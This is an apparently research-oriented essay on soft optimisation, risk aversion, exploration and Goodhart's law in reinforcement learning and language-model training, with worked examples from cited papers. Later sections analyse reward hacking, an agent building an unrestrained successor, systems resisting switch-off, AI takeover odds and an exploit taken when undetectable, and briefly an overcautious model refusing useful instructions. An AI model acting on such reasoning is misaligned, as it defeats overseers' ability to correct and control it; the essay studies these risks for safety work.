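Eysenbach and Levine's robot learnt many routes to its goal because the entropy bonus kept it trying moves that scored slightly worse. A penalty on uncertainty, by contrast, reduces exploration because it lowers the value of options the agent knows little about. The agent then avoids those options and never collects the data that would make it less uncertain.

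### Two options over a few rounds

Suppose option A always pays 5, and the agent knows this. Option B pays 8, but the agent starts with a normal belief about it with mean 6 and variance 4, and treats each payment as a noisy measurement with variance 4. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 1, the agent values B at 6 − 2 = 4, so it picks A, learns nothing about B, and faces the same choice in the next round. After a hundred rounds it has missed out on 300 units of reward.

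If the same agent chooses with a softmax at τ = 1 and a uniform reference policy, it picks B 27% of the time, so it usually tries B within a few rounds. The table shows what happens if every trial returns exactly 8.

| Trials of B so far | Mean | Variance | Value after the penalty | Chance of picking B next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 27% |
| 1 | 7.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.33 | 1.33 | 6.67 | 84% |
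| 3 | 7.50 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 88% |

A single trial reverses the ranking, and from then on even an agent with no softness would choose B. But softness can't always make up for the penalty. If the variance starts at 16, the penalised value of B is −2, and the softmax picks it about once in 1,100 rounds.

A softmax also explores without direction, because the chance of trying an option depends on its score, not on how much the agent could learn from it. An optimistic agent, which adds half the variance instead of subtracting it, values B at 8 and tries it immediately. If B were really worth 1, one trial would cut that value to 4.5, and the agent would go back to A having lost 4 units.

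Optimism therefore helps when the agent will face the same choice many times, but helps little when it must decide once from fixed data. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) describes this as the usual principle for such problems. In its experiments, the agent started with existing data and then collected more. Neither optimism nor pessimism was best throughout, but an algorithm that balanced the two stayed competitive with both.

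Training a language model against a fixed reward model is a special case because new answers provide new proxy scores but no information about the true reward unless someone labels them. Without those labels, more exploration finds more high-scoring answers, including exploits, but does not correct the reward model's errors.

### Temperatures that fall and temperatures that stay

Many developers use a softmax only as a training aid. In the experiments in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022), agents chose actions using a softmax with a temperature of 1 during training, but took the top-scoring action when tested. The softness helped them learn but did not limit how hard the finished agents optimised.

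Heitzig and Potham keep the robot's policy somewhat soft even at the end of training. In their 2025 grid experiment, the robot's inverse temperature β rose from 1 to 5 during training and stayed at 5. Under their power law, the robot chooses an action worth −1 over one worth −2 with probability 67% at β = 1 and 97% at β = 5. They give two reasons for keeping β finite. Some exploration lets the robot improve its model of the world, and some softness limits the damage if their measure of human power leaves out something important. The second reason still applies when the robot has nothing left to learn, so the final value of β should depend on how far the designers trust the measure. All five runs used the same schedule, so we can't tell from the experiment how the starting or final value of β affected the results.

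Risk aversion usually changes in the opposite direction, from weak to strong. In the single runs that Montero and colleagues used to choose their schedule, five rising schedules ended with an average HealthBench score of 0.11, compared with 0.07 for six constant settings. But scores varied widely within both groups, and the highest score at any point in training came from a constant coefficient of 5, so the runs are weak evidence that the gradual increase helped.

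### When caution hides success

A clearer reason to start out neutral towards risk is that risk-averse training can discard the episodes that went well. Greenberg's team studied agents that maximise CVaR, the average of their worst outcomes. The usual algorithm runs a batch of episodes, keeps only the worst few per cent and adjusts the policy to improve on those.

In a maze that illustrates the problem, an agent earns 16 for reaching a target and loses 1 for each step, up to a total of 32. The short route crosses a zone where, 20% of the time, a guard charges a random fee that averages 32. The average fee is therefore 6.4 across all crossings, but about 76 across the worst 5%. An agent that optimises for the worst 5% should take the longer route.

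The standard algorithm never learnt to take the long route. It used only the worst 5% of episodes, which was 20 in each batch of 400. In most batches, the agent had wandered about in all 20, met neither guard nor target, and finished with a return of −32. The algorithm weights each of these episodes by how far its return falls below the cut-off for the worst 5%. When all 20 have the same return, the cut-off equals that return, so every weight is zero and the policy doesn't change. At times the agent took the long route in half of its episodes, but the algorithm didn't use them because their returns were too high to be among the worst 20.

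Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success" and prove that it is hard to escape. If a share s of episodes tie for the worst return, and s is larger than the risk level α, the chance of escaping within n training steps of N episodes each is at most

$$n\,e^{-2N(s-\alpha)^2}.$$

With N = 400, s = 25% and α = 5%, the chance over a million steps is about one in 80 million, and larger batches reduce it further.

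Their remedy has two parts. The risk level starts at 1, where the agent learns from every episode, and falls linearly to its target over the first 80% of training. On its own, this taught the agent the short route, which is best on average. So they added a sampler that learns which conditions lead to bad outcomes and produces them more often, here by making guards more common and increasing the penalty they impose. With the sampler alone, the agent still failed to learn from successful episodes. With both parts, it practised in bad conditions but also learnt from the episodes that went well, and it found the long route.

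The combination also worked in two other simulations. In one, where a car had to follow an erratic driver, the combination cut the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes by 28%. The standard risk-averse algorithm did worse on that measure than training that ignored risk. In the other, the task was to rent enough servers to handle user requests. The standard algorithm learnt to keep eight running at all times, while the combined method kept five and added more at peaks.

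The method needs some control over the training conditions, and the schedule is a rule of thumb. For a language model, a developer could perhaps get a similar effect by oversampling the prompts most likely to produce harmful answers while still training on the good answers to those prompts.

### Seeking risk in order to explore

Some researchers go further and train agents to seek risk. *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023) describes a method that reverses the CVaR algorithm and learns only from episodes whose returns are above a chosen quantile. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, use the optimistic form of exponential utility, with b in place of 1/τ. A larger b moves the objective from the average reward towards the highest. They want to fix a side effect of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The training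 raises the chance that a single answer is correct (pass@1), but it often narrows the range of answers, so the chance that at least one of many answers is correct (pass@k) improves little or even falls.

In one toy problem, an agent chose among 100 options. The best option had a reward of 1.0, but the agent started with nearly all its probability around another peak with a reward of 0.6. It stayed there when b was below 4 and found the best option once b was 4 or more.

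A smaller example shows why ordinary training gets stuck. Suppose an agent picks an excellent action (reward 1) 1% of the time, a decent one (0.6) 50% of the time and a useless one (0) 49% of the time. The average reward is 0.31, so training reinforces both the excellent and the decent action. But the decent action comes up fifty times as often, so it is reinforced much more. After one ordinary update with a step size of 1, the excellent action's probability falls slightly, to 0.998%. With b = 8, it rises to 1.06%. Jiang's team prove that a large enough b always raises the best action's probability, but that increasing b beyond some point makes the improvement smaller.

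They then trained five language models and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the average pass@1 and pass@32 for three of the models, in per cent.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | Risk-seeking GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7, 30.5 | 21.4, 37.5 | 21.3, 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9, 28.7 | 26.6, 45.3 | 28.6, 48.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.8, 38.4 | 27.7, 48.1 | 30.3, 53.1 |

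Risk-seeking training raised pass@32 by 3 to 5 points over ordinary GRPO, with little or no drop in pass@1. The method in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which rewards the best of several answers directly, scored slightly higher than risk-seeking training on pass@32 for the 7-billion-parameter model (49.8%) but lower on pass@1 (26.3%). With hundreds of attempts per problem, two of the five models still did worse after risk-seeking training than before any training. Jiang and colleagues recommend b = 2, which is below the level needed to escape in their toy problem.

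That mismatch makes more sense in light of a result from Yu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring More, Reasoning Better*. When every answer is simply right or wrong, the risk-seeking rule multiplies all the ordinary advantages for a problem by the same number,

$$\frac{e^{b}-1}{b\,(1-p+p\,e^{b})},$$

where p is the share of the sampled answers that are correct. At b = 2, this is 2.28 for a problem the model solves once in 16 attempts and 0.46 for one it solves 15 times in 16. Training therefore gives hard problems about five times the weight of easy ones. It doesn't favour an unusual correct solution over a familiar one, and there is no mediocre answer worth 0.6 to escape from. Dividing by each group's standard deviation, as the original GRPO does, would cancel the multiplier completely, and both papers leave that step out.

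The rule also can't make up for a lack of correct answers. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 answers has a 1.6% chance of containing at least one correct answer. In the other groups, the advantages are zero for any value of b.

Yu's team applied the idea to diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill it in over several steps. They made b largest when most of the text was still masked and reduced it as words appeared, for example from 1.5 towards 0.75. On the AIME 2024 and 2025 competition problems, their 4-billion-parameter model beat ordinary GRPO by 1.2 and 1.9 points on pass@1, and by 8.9 and 10.0 points on pass@64. Most of this gain came from seeking risk rather than from varying b, since a constant b of 1.5 came within about 2 points of the schedule. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so 10 points is three problems. The team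 chose the schedules and the best checkpoints using the same test results, and repeated the testing but not the training.

All these gains come from tasks where a program can check the final answer, so they may not carry over to learned reward models.

### Does conservative training lead to more hacking later?

Cautious initial training might lead to more reward hacking later if it leaves the policy too narrow to explore. Sahoo and colleagues report such an effect in *Pessimism's Paradox*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on preference pairs with DPO, using KL coefficients of 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379, from least to most conservative. They then trained each version further against an ensemble of three small reward models, and used accuracy on school mathematics problems as the true reward. To measure hacking, they divided the proxy and true rewards by their starting values and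 added up the amount by which the proxy exceeded the true reward. The totals rose with the KL coefficient, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

Three settings are too few to establish a trend. If the coefficient had no effect, the results would still come out in rising order one time in six, so the reported p-value below 0.05 can't be right. The coefficient also set the strength of the KL penalty in the later training, so the three versions differed in more than their starting points.

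The measure is fragile. The gap was negative for most of the training, and the total ignores negative values. At the lowest coefficient, the gap fell to about −3 million. This could happen if the measured accuracy started at zero, making the formula divide by roughly one ten-millionth, and later rose to about 36%. If so, the least conservative model had become much better at mathematics.

The measured entropies don't support the proposed explanation that conservative training reduces the entropy of the model's answers and so leaves it fewer ways to make real improvements. They were nearly equal, at 0.81 to 0.82, and the most conservative model's entropy rose slightly during the later training. The theory doesn't clearly support the explanation either, because the paper states that entropy falls as the coefficient rises, but the derivation in its appendix gives the opposite result.

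Lowering the KL coefficient can either raise or lower the policy's entropy. Suppose the reference policy picks A 90% of the time and B 10%, and the reward favours B. When the coefficient is very high, the trained policy stays close to the reference and its entropy is about 0.33 nats. As the coefficient falls, the entropy rises to 0.69 nats, where A and B are equally likely, and then falls towards zero as the policy picks B more often.

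A policy that starts on a narrow peak can get stuck there, as in the 100-option problem, so the worry is reasonable. But staying close to a varied reference policy doesn't make a model narrow. I think this experiment gives almost no evidence that conservatism itself leads to hacking.

### Exploring with one objective and acting with another

An agent can gather data under one objective and act on it under another. In the two-option example, an optimistic agent could try B three times and pass the results to a cautious agent, which would then value B at 7 and choose it. If B had turned out to be worth 1, the cautious agent would have chosen A.

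Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train a single policy that takes the CVaR level as an input, so that a developer can choose how risk-averse the model is when using it. On models of 70 million to 8 billion parameters, this policy performed about as well as separate policies trained for each level. The aim was flexibility, but such a policy might also learn from successful answers at risk-neutral levels and still act cautiously at risk-averse ones.

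This division of labour limits over-optimisation only if exploration brings in information about the true reward. A developer could let an exploratory version of the model write unusual answers, ask people to rate the ones on which the reward models disagree, and retrain the reward models before training a cautious policy for release. If the old reward models grade the unusual answers instead, exploration is more likely to find answers that they wrongly score highly. Sampling at a high temperature may not be enough to find unusual answers. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) used the model's internal representations to search for novel answers, and this did better than random sampling for most combinations of model and task.

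Exploration is unsafe when trying something once can do lasting damage. Suppose option B would destroy the agent. An optimistic agent tries B in the first round. The cautious agent with a softmax picks B 27% of the time, so it has a 96% chance of trying it within ten rounds. The cautious agent without a softmax never tries B, because of the same penalty that earlier made it miss a good option.

The danger therefore depends on where the exploration takes place. A language model can write a thousand wrong proofs for a checker and waste only computing time, and a simulated guard can't hurt anyone. But Greenberg's team also suggest oversampling the riskiest hours of the day when collecting data to train a self-driving car. On real roads, the car would learn more about danger, but it would be driving half-trained when accidents are most likely.

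## Why not let the agent maximise expected utility with the right uncertainty?

Softness and risk aversion both reduce the reward an agent gets when its scores are right. An agent that knows how unreliable its scores are might need neither, because it could account for that unreliability when it estimates each option's true reward, and then pick the option with the highest estimate.

### The case for plain maximisation

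Let f(y) be the average true reward of option y, given all the proxy scores the agent has seen:

$$f(y) = \mathbb{E}[V(y)\mid U].$$

Now let the agent use those scores to pick an option Y by any rule it likes, random or not. If its beliefs are correct, then

$$\mathbb{E}[V(Y)] = \mathbb{E}[f(Y)] \le \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_y f(y)\bigr].$$

The equality holds because the rule uses only the scores, and f already averages over the uncertainty that remains once the scores are known. The right-hand side is the agent's average payoff if it always chooses the option with the highest f, so no softmax, quantiliser or variance penalty can do better on average. The optimiser's curse also disappears, because the chosen option is worth as much on average as the agent expected.

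Suppose true rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Option A has a measured score of 3 with error variance 1, and option B has a measured score of 10 with error variance 99. The estimates of true reward are 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 for A and 10 × 1/100 = 0.1 for B, so the agent takes A despite its lower score. A softmax over these estimates at τ = 1 would take B 20% of the time and get an average reward of 1.22. Given a third option with a known reward of 1.4, an agent with a variance penalty (a = 1) would choose it over A and get 0.1 less reward on average.

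The estimate also doesn't have to rise with the score. Suppose 99% of scores have an error variance of 1 and the other 1% have an error variance of 99, and the agent can't tell which are which. A fairly high score probably belongs to a good option, but a very high one is almost certainly an error. The estimate peaks at about 1.90 for a score near 4.25 and falls to 0.10 for a score of 10, so an agent that maximises f avoids the extreme scores without any added caution.

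This objection is compatible with concave utilities. If the designers care less about each extra unit of something, V itself should be concave in it. But a concave transform can't further correct for errors in U, because f already accounts for them.

### When the beliefs are wrong

The argument works only if the agent's beliefs are correct, and designers need a way to obtain correct beliefs. In the last example, suppose the agent thinks one score in 10,000 is unreliable, when one in 100 actually is.

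| Proxy score | Average true reward | The agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.48 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.87 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1.53 | 2.48 |
| 6 | 0.34 | 2.74 |
| 7 | 0.08 | 1.10 |

Given one option at each of these scores, the agent chooses the one that scores 6. It expects 2.74 and gets 0.34. Its estimates are nearly right for ordinary scores, but maximising makes it choose the score where they are least accurate.

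If the choice is limited to scores from 3 to 6, a softmax over the same estimates at τ = 1 gets 1.12 on average, less than the 1.30 from a random pick. With correct beliefs, the maximiser would choose the 4 and get 1.87, while the softmax would get 1.55. The softmax therefore does 0.32 worse than the maximiser when the beliefs are right and 0.78 better when they are wrong in this way.

A defender of maximisation can answer that the agent should also be unsure how many scores are unreliable. That would work here, because scores above 5.5 turn up about 37 times as often as the agent expects, so it could correct its beliefs without learning a single true reward. Other errors can't be detected from the scores alone. If every long answer scores 2 points too high, the scores look just as they would if long answers really were better. The agent also has to start with some belief about how many scores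 are unreliable, and that belief can be wrong too.

Abram Demski makes a similar argument in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, where he withdraws his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats regressional Goodhart. He thinks calibration deals with most of the predictable disappointment. An agent is calibrated if nobody could improve its estimates by systematically raising or lowering them. Bayesian reasoning doesn't guarantee this when the agent's starting beliefs are wrong. Calibration also comes from experience, so it offers little protection at extreme scores that the agent has rarely seen.

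Guarantees for Bayesian learning also tend to assume realisability, meaning that the truth is among the hypotheses the agent considers. A model that Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, takes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell makes it possible to see how much this matters. The world contains amounts x of happiness and y of beauty, neither of which can fall below zero, and limited resources require that

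$$2^x + 2^y \le 20.$$

The true value is x + y, which is highest at 6.64, when x and y are equal. Maximising a proxy that counts only happiness, x, raises x to 4.25 and lowers y to 0. The total falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world started with 3 of each, but rises slightly, from 4, if it started with 2 of each. Neth proves that maximising a proxy eventually makes things worse than they are now if the proxy omits a feature that matters enough. The feature must currently be above its minimum, and every achievable world where it is at its minimum must be worse than the present one.

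If the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that beauty counts as much as happiness, it maximises x + y/2 and reaches a true value of 6.47. With a 10% chance it still reaches 5.05. Below about 5%, beauty goes to zero, as it would with no doubt. Moderate uncertainty therefore recovers most of the loss, but only for features that the designers thought to include, because the agent assigns any other feature a probability of zero.

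Even a true reward that is on the list can lose out. Suppose every candidate reward runs from 0 to 1, and the agent gives the true one a probability of w. The best plan for the true reward has an expected value of at least w. Whichever plan the agent picks must match that, so its true reward v satisfies wv + (1 − w) ≥ w, or

$$v \ge \frac{2w-1}{w}.$$

At w = 0.6 the true reward is at least 1/3. At w = 0.5 or below there is no guarantee, because the agent may find a plan that scores well on all the wrong candidates but terribly on the right one. Demski acknowledges that this worst case is too pessimistic, since plausible candidates fit the same evidence and will often agree.

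Stuart Armstrong, whose argument for Bayesian uncertainty prompted the essay, replies that losses are also smaller if the true reward falls steeply when something important runs short. Suppose an agent thinks its designers want paperclips with probability 60% and staples with probability 40%. If value is proportional to the amount of material put into the product they want, the agent makes only paperclips. If value is the square root of that amount, the agent puts 69% of its material into paperclips and 31% into staples. It hedges because the utility is concave, while still maximising expected utility. But the designers have to know that the true reward has this shape.

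The inequality also assumes that errors don't depend on how the agent chooses. Suppose 100 options each score 1, and an adversary who knows the agent's rule can make one of them worth −99. An agent whose choice is predictable gets −99, while one that picks at random averages 0. Demski therefore expects any full answer to Goodhart's law to include some randomisation. A Bayesian who foresaw the adversary would randomise too, so the example counts more against ignoring adversaries than against Bayesian reasoning.

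### Setting the softness from measured error

One proposal is to assume that the agent's beliefs will be imperfect and measure how imperfect they are. The designers test the learned reward on fresh cases from the reference policy and calculate an upper limit on its average error. The agent then chooses the mixture of plans with the highest worst-case reward across all possible true rewards within that limit.

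The simplest version limits the average size of the error to k and uses the quantiliser's earlier guarantee, its average score minus k/q. If scores under the reference policy are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the guarantee is

$$1-\frac{q}{2}-\frac{k}{q},$$

which is highest at q = √(2k), where it equals 1 − √(2k).

| Limit on average error (k) | Best fraction (q) | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|
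| 0.08 | 40% | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.005 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 0.00005 | 1% | 0.99 |

The designers no longer have to guess q, and a more reliable reward lets the agent optimise harder. Demski finds the same property of quantilisers appealing. In a more detailed version of the proposal, which limits how surprising the true values can be under the learned beliefs, the best rule isn't always a quantiliser and may also skip the top options if the estimates there are too noisy.

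This is a good answer to the Bayesian objection, because designers can measure an average error on ordinary cases much more easily than they can arrive at a full set of correct beliefs. But it requires a lot of caution. If the reward made no errors on 1,000 test cases, the designers could be 95% confident that k is below about 0.003, which allows a q of 7.7%. To justify a q of 1%, they would need about 60,000 test cases without an error. Looser methods of calculating the limit on k require even more caution. If the right limit is 0.02 but the designers can only establish 0.16, the guarantee falls from 0.80 to 0.43. A competitor who skips the calculation will have a more capable agent.

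The method also depends on a reference policy, as the quantiliser does. The test cases must come from the distribution that the agent will sample from, and someone has to supply their true values. For an agent that acts over many steps, each case is a whole plan, so labelling it means judging how the whole plan turned out.

### Can anyone find the breaking point in advance?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, think that developers will not be able to measure how far they can safely optimise. They argue that a trained model misses even a perfectly written objective because its network is limited, its data are finite and its training stops short of the optimum. The written objective also misses what the developers want, because people's preferences are vague and depend on context. Some gap between proxy and goal is therefore certain.

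The effect of strong optimisation then depends on the gap's extreme values. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that a gap with a long tail favours Goodhart's law, so much so that optimising the measure can harm the goal. In the settings studied so far, optimisation stays useful if the goal has the heavier tail. As the gap's tail gets heavier, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. But nobody can write down the true goal, so nobody can calculate the gap's tail. Maier and colleagues conclude that harm is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, that the point where it begins can't be located beforehand, and that developers need a principled limit on optimisation. They suggest stopping training early, with a safety margin, or restricting model size.

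It is hard to dispute that a gap always exists, but the claim that harm is the default is much weaker. A gap may have many dimensions in which to grow without having a heavy tail, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. That evidence isn't decisive, because it concerns scores for individual texts, while Maier and colleagues consider the distribution of whole trained models. Even light tails don't rule out harm if the error depends on the true reward.

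Whether developers can find the breaking point depends on what they can measure. Gao and colleagues could predict the decline under best-of-n because a gold model supplied unlimited true scores. Without such a model, developers can still use what Neth calls "chill optimization", in which they maximise the best proxy available, stop as soon as things start to get worse, build a better proxy and begin again. They need only a sense of whether true value is rising or falling. Karwowski and colleagues similarly propose early stopping. But Neth notes that the strategy could fail if harm shows up late, if something else caused the harm, or if the system resists being switched off.

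Maier and colleagues worry most about the last of these. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays running and gains resources, so they expect strong optimisation to favour systems that resist correction. Developers who wait for the decline may then be unable to act on it. If they are right, watching for the decline isn't enough for the most capable agents, although it may be enough for a model that only writes summaries.

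The proposed safety margin is measured from the point where the proxy fails, so developers who can't locate that point don't know how much margin they have left. True reward may even fall from the start of optimisation. A quantiliser avoids this problem because its limit depends on how much harm the reference policy does, which developers can observe, rather than on where the proxy fails.

### Would a soft agent stay soft?

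An agent is reflectively stable if it has no reason to replace its own decision rule when it gets the chance. Soft agents may not be stable in this sense. A softmax agent, for example, can build a successor that always takes the highest-scoring action, and building that successor may itself score very well.

Suppose the reference policy builds such a successor once in a million times, and the successor would collect 500 more units of proxy reward than the agent over its lifetime. At τ = 1, the softmax multiplies the one-in-a-million odds by $e^{500}$, so the agent is practically certain to build it. The KL penalty for building it is only about 14 units, and it doesn't cover anything the successor does afterwards. If it did, the agent would gain nothing by building the successor, since the softmax policy is already optimal for the penalised objective. Stability therefore depends on whether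 the designers can extend the penalty to the agent's influence on other machines.

A quantiliser is safer at any one decision. With q = 1%, it builds the successor at most 100 times as often as the reference policy, which is at most once in 10,000 decisions. But over 10,000 decisions, the chance can reach 63%, and a single success is enough. One suggested safeguard adds a penalty for plans that gain far more power than ordinary ones. This would catch most successors worth building, but the measure of power would be another proxy.

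A soft agent's stability also depends on why it is soft. If softness is only its rule for turning scores into choices, a successor that maximises those scores will look better to it. If it is soft because it believes the highest scores are often wrong, a successor that trusts them will look worse. The second kind of agent is more stable, but it needs beliefs about where its reward fails, and those are hard to supply.

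A mean-variance agent is time-inconsistent, so it has a reason to restrict its own future choices. An agent with exponential utility is risk-averse too, but it has no such reason. Forethought argues that the exponential-utility agent's preferences also satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, so nobody can lead it through a series of trades that guarantees it a loss.

Repeated gambles are a harder test. An agent with exponential utility and a = 0.01 per dollar prefers a sure $40 to a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing. A hundred such tosses pay $5,000 on average, and less than $4,000 only about 2% of the time. Many risk-averse agents would prefer the whole series to a sure $4,000, and might conclude that they should take each toss too. But under exponential utility, the certainty equivalents of independent gambles add up. Each toss is worth $38 to the agent, so the hundred are worth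 $3,800 and it still prefers the sure $4,000. The same reasoning applies to a hundred copies of the agent that each face one toss.

This preference is consistent, though it looks odd, and Forethought sees nothing that would push a reflective agent to give it up. The agent is stable because it is already a full maximiser, so its stability offers no protection if its utility function is wrong.

### Caution about resources

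Risk aversion can be useful even when designers expect the agent's goals to be wrong. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AIs to place diminishing value on additional money and computing power. If a takeover has a 50% chance of success, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and values each one equally will attempt it unless people offer it more than half of everything. An AI with steeply diminishing returns would accept much less.

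The proposal's standard example is a choice between a sure $40 and an even chance of $100 or nothing. With $u(w) = 1-e^{-aw}$, the expected utilities are:

| Risk aversion per dollar (a) | Sure $40 | Even chance of $100 | Certainty equivalent of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.330 | 0.316 | $38.0 |
| 0.005 | 0.181 | 0.197 | $43.8 |

The agent takes the sure sum at a = 0.01 and the gamble at a = 0.005. It is indifferent between them at about a = 0.0082, so this one choice shows only whether an agent's a is above or below that value.

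Now suppose a takeover succeeds with probability s and brings unlimited wealth, while people keep a promise to pay x dollars with probability p. Failure leaves the AI with nothing in either case. Utility never exceeds 1, so the takeover is worth at most s, and the AI cooperates if

$$x > -\frac{1}{a}\log\left(1-\frac{s}{p}\right).$$

With s = 50% and a = 0.01, a payment of about $81 is enough if the AI is 90% sure of getting it. If it thinks the takeover is more likely to succeed than the payment is to arrive, no amount is enough. Forethought accepts that its proposal could therefore fail with extremely powerful AIs, and hopes to make deals with less powerful ones first.

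An agent that is too risk-averse may steal a small sum rather than cooperate for a larger but less certain one. If it can either steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394, it cooperates at a = 0.01 but steals when a is above about 0.07. It may also refuse useful instructions that slightly raise the risk of what it considers a catastrophe. Trainers still have a wide range of coefficients to aim for, because even one in a million allows a deal, although the price with s = 50% and p = 51% rises to about $3.9 million.

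### Training models to be risk-averse

Trainers can offer only small gambles, but the choice that matters most has enormous stakes. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor et al., 2026) tests whether caution carries over to high stakes by training Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on low-stakes choices. At astronomical stakes, the untrained model picked the safe "cooperate" option 2.45% of the time. Training on worked answers raised this to about 65%, or 67% with added questions on which several options tie, and DPO raised it to 46%. That is a large change across a gap of 98 orders of magnitude in stakes, but even the best-trained model failed to cooperate about a third of the time, so it isn't much of a safeguard.

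Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained a model on descriptions of the desired character rather than on examples of the test. They wrote 12 short first-person "constitutions", with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and specified exponential utility with a = 0.01. One copy of the model responded to 960 open-ended situations. Another copy, with the constitution in its prompt, served as a teacher, and training moved the first copy's word probabilities towards the teacher's. None of the situations used the test's format, a menu of options with numerical probabilities.

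The method made two Gemma models, with 12 and 31 billion parameters, about as cautious as their teachers. Two Qwen models improved much less on the standard test, where models trained on the test's own format did better. But when the researchers changed the format, for example by hiding the decision inside a larger task or replacing numbers with words such as "likely", the best Qwen students chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the format-trained models. On Gemma, the format-trained models did as well as the students or better. The Qwen figures are for the best of 12 students, so they probably overstate the method's benefit somewhat.

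Describing what kind of agent the model is worked better on all four models than giving it procedures to follow. Adding worked examples usually made the models less cautious. General knowledge hardly changed, but all four models became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious. On gambles close to the point of indifference, it always refused the bet without calculating, so it seems to have learnt to dislike risk, but not by the intended amount.

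One test question shows how extreme the intended amount of risk aversion is. An agent with $70,000 in the bank can take either an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 or a 78% chance of gaining $890,000, and in both cases it loses everything if the gamble fails. For a = 0.01, the first is the correct answer, although the second is worth about $665,000 more on average. The test questions are also hypothetical and about money, so a model that answers them correctly may still behave differently when it has a real opportunity to gain power.

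None of this stops an agent from exploiting a reward error when the gain is certain. Suppose honest work earns a sure $40 and an undetectable exploit earns a sure $100. Exponential utility always rises with reward, so the agent takes the $100 at every value of a. Forethought acknowledges that cheating on tasks is compatible with risk aversion about resources. Risk aversion affects the choice only if cheating is a gamble. If detection means earning nothing, a risk-neutral agent stops cheating once the chance of detection passes 60%, and an agent with a = 0.01 stops at 48%.
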